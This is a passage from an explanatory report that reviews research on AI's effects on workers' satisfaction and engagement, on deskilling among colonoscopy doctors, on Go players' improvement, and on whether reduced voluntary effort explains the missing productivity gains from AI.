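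With so little use, an effect on users can disappear in a national average. Suppose a tenth of workers use AI and it lowers their job satisfaction by 0.25 SD. The national average would fall by only 0.025 SD, which a survey of a few thousand people could not detect. Studies that compare users with non-users avoid this problem but must account for other differences between the two groups.

### Well-being and job satisfaction

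Finland has one of the few representative surveys that asked individual workers about AI. Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI and Worker Well-Being*, analysed the 2023 answers of 5,742 employees. About 9% used AI in their own work, 19% did not use it but worked somewhere that did, and 71% said their workplace had none. The question covered older technology, such as speech recognition and machine translation, as well as chatbots.

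On a five-point scale, AI users' job satisfaction was 0.13 points higher than that of people in workplaces without AI. But people who worked alongside AI users without using it themselves were also more satisfied, by 0.10 points, so much of the difference probably came from the kind of workplace that uses AI. When Bryson and colleagues controlled for age, education, occupation, industry, health and other characteristics, the users' advantage shrank to 0.05 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

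Bryson and colleagues warn that with so few AI users they may have missed a real link. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.14 points, which leaves more room for a gain in satisfaction than for a loss. A fall of 0.07 SD, the size of the AI label's effect on task meaning, would be about 0.06 points, which is outside that range. The data could still hide a loss if people who already liked their jobs were more likely to take up AI. Job satisfaction is also different from work meaning.

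The same survey measured *work engagement*, the energy and enthusiasm people bring to their jobs, with three statements such as "I am enthusiastic about my work". AI users scored 0.12 SD higher than people in workplaces without AI, after the same adjustments. People who said it was "totally true" that AI was an essential part of their work scored 0.36 SD higher than people who did not use it. These results weigh against the idea that AI lowers motivation, as Wu and colleagues' participants reported when they went back to working alone. But the highest-scoring group had only 99 people, and enthusiastic employees may be more likely to try new tools and build their work around them. The survey asked about AI use only once, so it can't show whether AI use or enthusiasm came first.

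Finnish workers had not become more afraid of replacement either. In 2018, 7.9% thought that technology threatened to replace their work in the near future, compared with 7.8% in 2023. The fear was more common among people who used AI themselves (15.5%) than among those in workplaces without it (5.4%). Bryson and colleagues suggest that Finland's strong safety net and high level of trust may soften people's reactions. If so, the results would not carry over to countries where losing a job is more dangerous. The survey is also three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

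A German study by Giuntella and others (2025) also found little overall effect. According to Nikolova and colleagues' summary, people in occupations more exposed to AI were generally as satisfied with their jobs and lives as others, and may have been more satisfied with their health. People who worked directly with AI had slightly lower well-being. One drawback of measuring exposure by occupation is that a translator who has never used a chatbot counts the same as one who uses it all day.

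Two other surveys had conflicting results on life satisfaction. In the 2026 American survey, people who used AI for more tasks were more satisfied with their lives. Using AI for 1 SD more tasks was associated with 0.11 SD higher life satisfaction after the researchers adjusted for socioeconomic status, type of occupation and remote work. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, a study of more than 8,000 employees in 27 European countries, found that people with more exposure to AI at work had slightly lower life satisfaction and felt less financially secure.

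The two studies may have reached different results because they counted different things as AI. The American study counted the tasks people used AI for. The European measure included algorithms that allocate work and systems that track employees automatically. An employee can like a program that drafts her letters but hate one that times her breaks. Both associations are small, and neither study can show that AI caused them.

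Wen, Lei and Liu (2025), in *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects*, found a much larger association. They surveyed the same 1,108 employees of six companies in June 2024, December 2024 and June 2025. Employees who scored 1 SD higher on dependence on AI at the start scored 0.36 SD lower on work engagement a year later, after controlling for initial engagement and how much they used AI. Lower self-efficacy at work, measured halfway through, statistically accounted for about 40% of this difference.

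However, the scale for dependence was adapted from a questionnaire about smartphone addiction, with statements such as "I rely too much on AI". Agreeing with that is a self-criticism, so people who lack confidence in their work may agree more readily. Wen and colleagues measured self-efficacy only once, six months in, so they cannot tell whether dependence lowered it or the dependent employees were already less confident. The study shows that employees who felt more dependent on AI were less engaged later, but it does not show the same for employees who used AI more. A quarter of the participants used it for less than ten minutes a day.

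### The tasks people like

Average satisfaction could hold steady even if AI took over the parts of their jobs that people liked, as long as something else, such as a pay rise, made up for it. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, looked at which parts of jobs AI is likely to affect. They asked 202 American workers to rate 171 tasks from occupations they knew well, using 33 statements and questions on, for instance, whether a task needed new ideas, how much freedom it gave them and whether it made them content with their work.

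To cover more than 171 tasks, the researchers then had GPT-4o rate 10,131 tasks as if it were a worker in each occupation. Tasks that AI could plausibly do or speed up scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom. Tasks that it probably could not do or speed up scored higher for emotional awareness, meeting people in person, building relationships and social connection. For example, AI can already produce an art director's first layout, but counselling a student with both academic and personal problems is still largely human work.

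When Ranjit and colleagues used only the human ratings, they confirmed six of these seven differences. The exception was creativity, which matters most for understanding what happens when AI does the creative part. The finding that AI is especially likely to affect creative tasks therefore depends on GPT-4o's ratings, and the evidence for those ratings is weaker than it looks. Adding GPT-4o as an extra rater raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.63 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers shuffled GPT-4o's ratings so that they no longer matched the tasks, adding them still produced nearly three-quarters of that improvement.

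The researchers also used patents to estimate which tasks AI could do, counting the highest-scoring quarter as exposed. A patent describes what its inventors think a machine could do, but employers may never buy the machine. Even if they do, it may do only part of a task. An art director who gets ten rough layouts from AI could lose the pleasure of sketching or gain an afternoon to work on the idea behind the campaign. The study shows where a loss of meaning could happen, but researchers would need to follow the same workers before and after AI arrived to see whether it does.

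### Artists and mathematicians

If AI were already taking creative work away, artists might be working fewer hours. The news organisation Semafor describes an analysis of Gallup polling data that identified which artistic occupations AI could most plausibly replace. Composers and art directors were among the most exposed, and dancers among the least. Even the most exposed artists worked slightly more hours in 2024 than in 2022. Artists used AI somewhat more than the average American, often to try out ideas, make drafts or organise their work.

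Data on hours show how much people work but give little evidence of why. An illustrator may work longer because she has more commissions, because she enjoys experimenting with AI, or because clients now pay less for each picture and she needs the money. People who have given up on artistic careers may also be missing from the figures, which would make artists as a group look busier. The comparison ends in 2024, when AI was much worse at making pictures and music than it is now.

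Many young mathematicians, who have had to deal with much stronger AI, are pessimistic about staying in the field. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the share might be higher now.

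People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, so 70% could be too high for the profession as a whole. The figure is also about career plans, which AI may affect for different reasons. Some people may expect fewer jobs, some may expect to enjoy the work less, and some may doubt that their own theorems would matter if a machine could prove them. Only the last reason resembles the loss of meaning in Gans's theory. People's fears also don't always predict what they do. Finnish workers who feared replacement in 2018 were generally no more likely than others to change occupation, return to study or lose their jobs over the next five years, though they were thinking of much weaker technology.

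### Doctors who found fewer growths

Measuring deskilling takes records of what people can do, because surveys of feelings cannot detect it. The best-known records come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the video during the examination.

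Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Zhou (2025) summarises their results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5).

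A fall of that size matters to patients, but AI may not have caused it. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more. The study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped test this explanation.

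Differences between the patients could also have affected the detection rate. The later group included more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, which should have raised the rate. But Zhou says it is unclear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI. If staff steered higher-risk patients towards the AI, doctors would have found fewer adenomas in the others even without losing any skill.

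Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Osmani suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Zhou and others cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a mark might keep doing so on days without AI. The detection rate would then fall at once, and it might recover just as fast.

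In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) compared doctors' results before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies across the three phases, and the study measured the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, neither group's results without AI had detectably changed between the first and last phases.

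This is reassuring, but it conflicts with the Polish study less than it seems to. The interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and formed no new habit. And the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when their unaided results fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, hospitals that use AI only on some days would still have the problem.

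Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result a reassuring signal. But doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide some loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

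### Go players who got better

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Since 2016, computer programs have played it far better than any human. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares humans and programs using Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. No human has passed 3,900, while the program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual formula, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

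Human Go players nonetheless improved. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes research by Choi and others in which the quality of human moves was fairly stable until a strong free program appeared in early 2017. Move quality then rose for less than two years before levelling off, and younger players improved much more than older ones. Players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly while their peers did. The Polish study has no such comparison group, so the Go evidence is better for separating the effect of AI from other changes.

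*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) reports that the moves also became more novel. Players might have seemed to improve by memorising the program's preferred moves without much understanding, so the researchers removed every human move that matched the program's best choice. The quality of the remaining moves still rose sharply. The researchers have not established that novelty caused the improvement, but the players had evidently learned something they could use in positions where they did not play the program's move.

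| | Polish doctors | Norwegian doctors | Go players |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI helped | During some examinations | During examinations in the middle phase | In study and review, between games |
| Who made the unaided judgement | The doctor, while still using AI on other patients | The doctor, after the AI had gone | The player, in every game |
| Comparison | Before and after | Before and after, same doctors | Before and after, and players without access |
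| Unaided result | Fell by 6 percentage points | No detectable change | Better and more novel moves |

Part of the contrast may come from when the AI helps. A Go player makes every decision alone during a game and uses the program afterwards to see where its moves would have differed, so the player gets a full game of practice before any correction. In colonoscopy, the AI marks a growth while the doctor is still looking, so the doctor may never find out whether they would have seen it. This fits the tests of unaided performance, in which people seemed to keep their abilities when they still did the thinking that the test required.

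Go players also have a strong reason to learn. Their results depend on what they can do without the program, so they gain nothing from relying on it, whereas a doctor's employer may judge only what the doctor and the AI achieve together. Go also has so many possible positions that even experts can discover new ideas, while spotting growths depends more on steady attention, which can slip even when a doctor has forgotten nothing. The younger players and the less experienced doctors responded most to AI, while the Polish doctors had habits formed over nearly three decades.

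These explanations are guesses based on a comparison between two very different activities. Hospitals could test the explanation about timing by randomly assigning doctors to two groups. One group would see the AI's marks live, and the other would work more like Go players, marking up a recording themselves before seeing what the AI had found. If timing matters, the second group should do better on later examinations without AI.

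Go also shows that people can still want to do something well when a machine is far better at it. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that the arrival of superhuman Go programs made the game more popular. But people play Go to compete with each other, and a program's perfect game does not replace that. A marketing campaign needs only a good slogan, whoever writes it, so professional Go players are a poor guide to how marketing staff will feel.

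### Lost effort and the missing productivity gains

In experiments, people with AI often produce much more, but comparable gains have been hard to find in the figures for whole economies. Nikolova and colleagues use their result to suggest that if workers put in less voluntary effort when AI plays a large part, that might cancel some of the gains.

Their argument has a gap, because the productivity experiments measured people who knew they were using AI. If those people made less effort on the task, the measured gain already reflects it. Lost effort can only help explain the puzzle if it occurs in work the experiments did not measure. For instance, workers might suggest fewer improvements, help colleagues less or put less effort into their other tasks.

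As a rough calculation, if voluntary effort fell by 13%, as in the pooled slogan results, but only in the 5.2% of American working hours in which people use AI, the economy would lose 0.052 × 0.13, or about 0.7%, of all voluntary effort. This assumes that people spread their voluntary effort evenly over their working hours, that reading one line about who wrote a slogan has the same effect as using AI in a job, and that the share of people who offer something is a fair measure of their effort. None of these assumptions is certain. The calculation also applies an effect that comes mostly from the Dutch sample to American working hours.

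| Assumption | Voluntary effort lost |
|---|---|
| 13% fall in 5.2% of hours | 0.7% |
| The fall is 2.5%, the low end of its interval | 0.1% |
| The fall is 24%, the high end | 1.2% |
| The fall is 2%, the American estimate alone | 0.1% |
| The 16% who use AI daily use it in every working hour | 2.1% |
| AI hours contain a fifth of all voluntary effort | 2.6% |
| The fall affects every working hour of the 43% who use generative AI | 5.6% |

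A 0.7% loss of voluntary effort would reduce output by much less than 0.7%, because most output comes from work that people are paid to do. Ranjit and colleagues cite a productivity gain of roughly 14% from AI in customer support. If AI raised output by that much in 5.2% of hours everywhere, total output would rise by about 0.7%. If, for illustration, voluntary effort produced a tenth of all output, the loss would be about 0.07% of output, or roughly a tenth of the gain. Under these assumptions, wider use of AI would not change that proportion, because the gain and the loss would grow at the same rate.

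The low number of hours is therefore a simpler explanation for the puzzle. Even a large gain in one hour out of twenty raises output by less than 1%, which is easy to miss among an economy's normal fluctuations. Lost effort may also contribute, but on these figures only a little.

The loss could become important if it spread beyond the hours in which people use AI. In the last row of the table, it is about eight times the original figure with the same number of users. An employee who knows that software can produce ideas at any time might stop offering her own, even in meetings where nobody is using a computer. Wu and colleagues found that people felt less motivated on their next task without AI, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously, although they measured motivation only minutes later. Reich and Teeny's experiment suggests the opposite, since people who thought AI had written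 a story were more willing to write one themselves. If that happened at work, crediting AI would increase voluntary effort, and the economic gains would be larger than the experiments imply.
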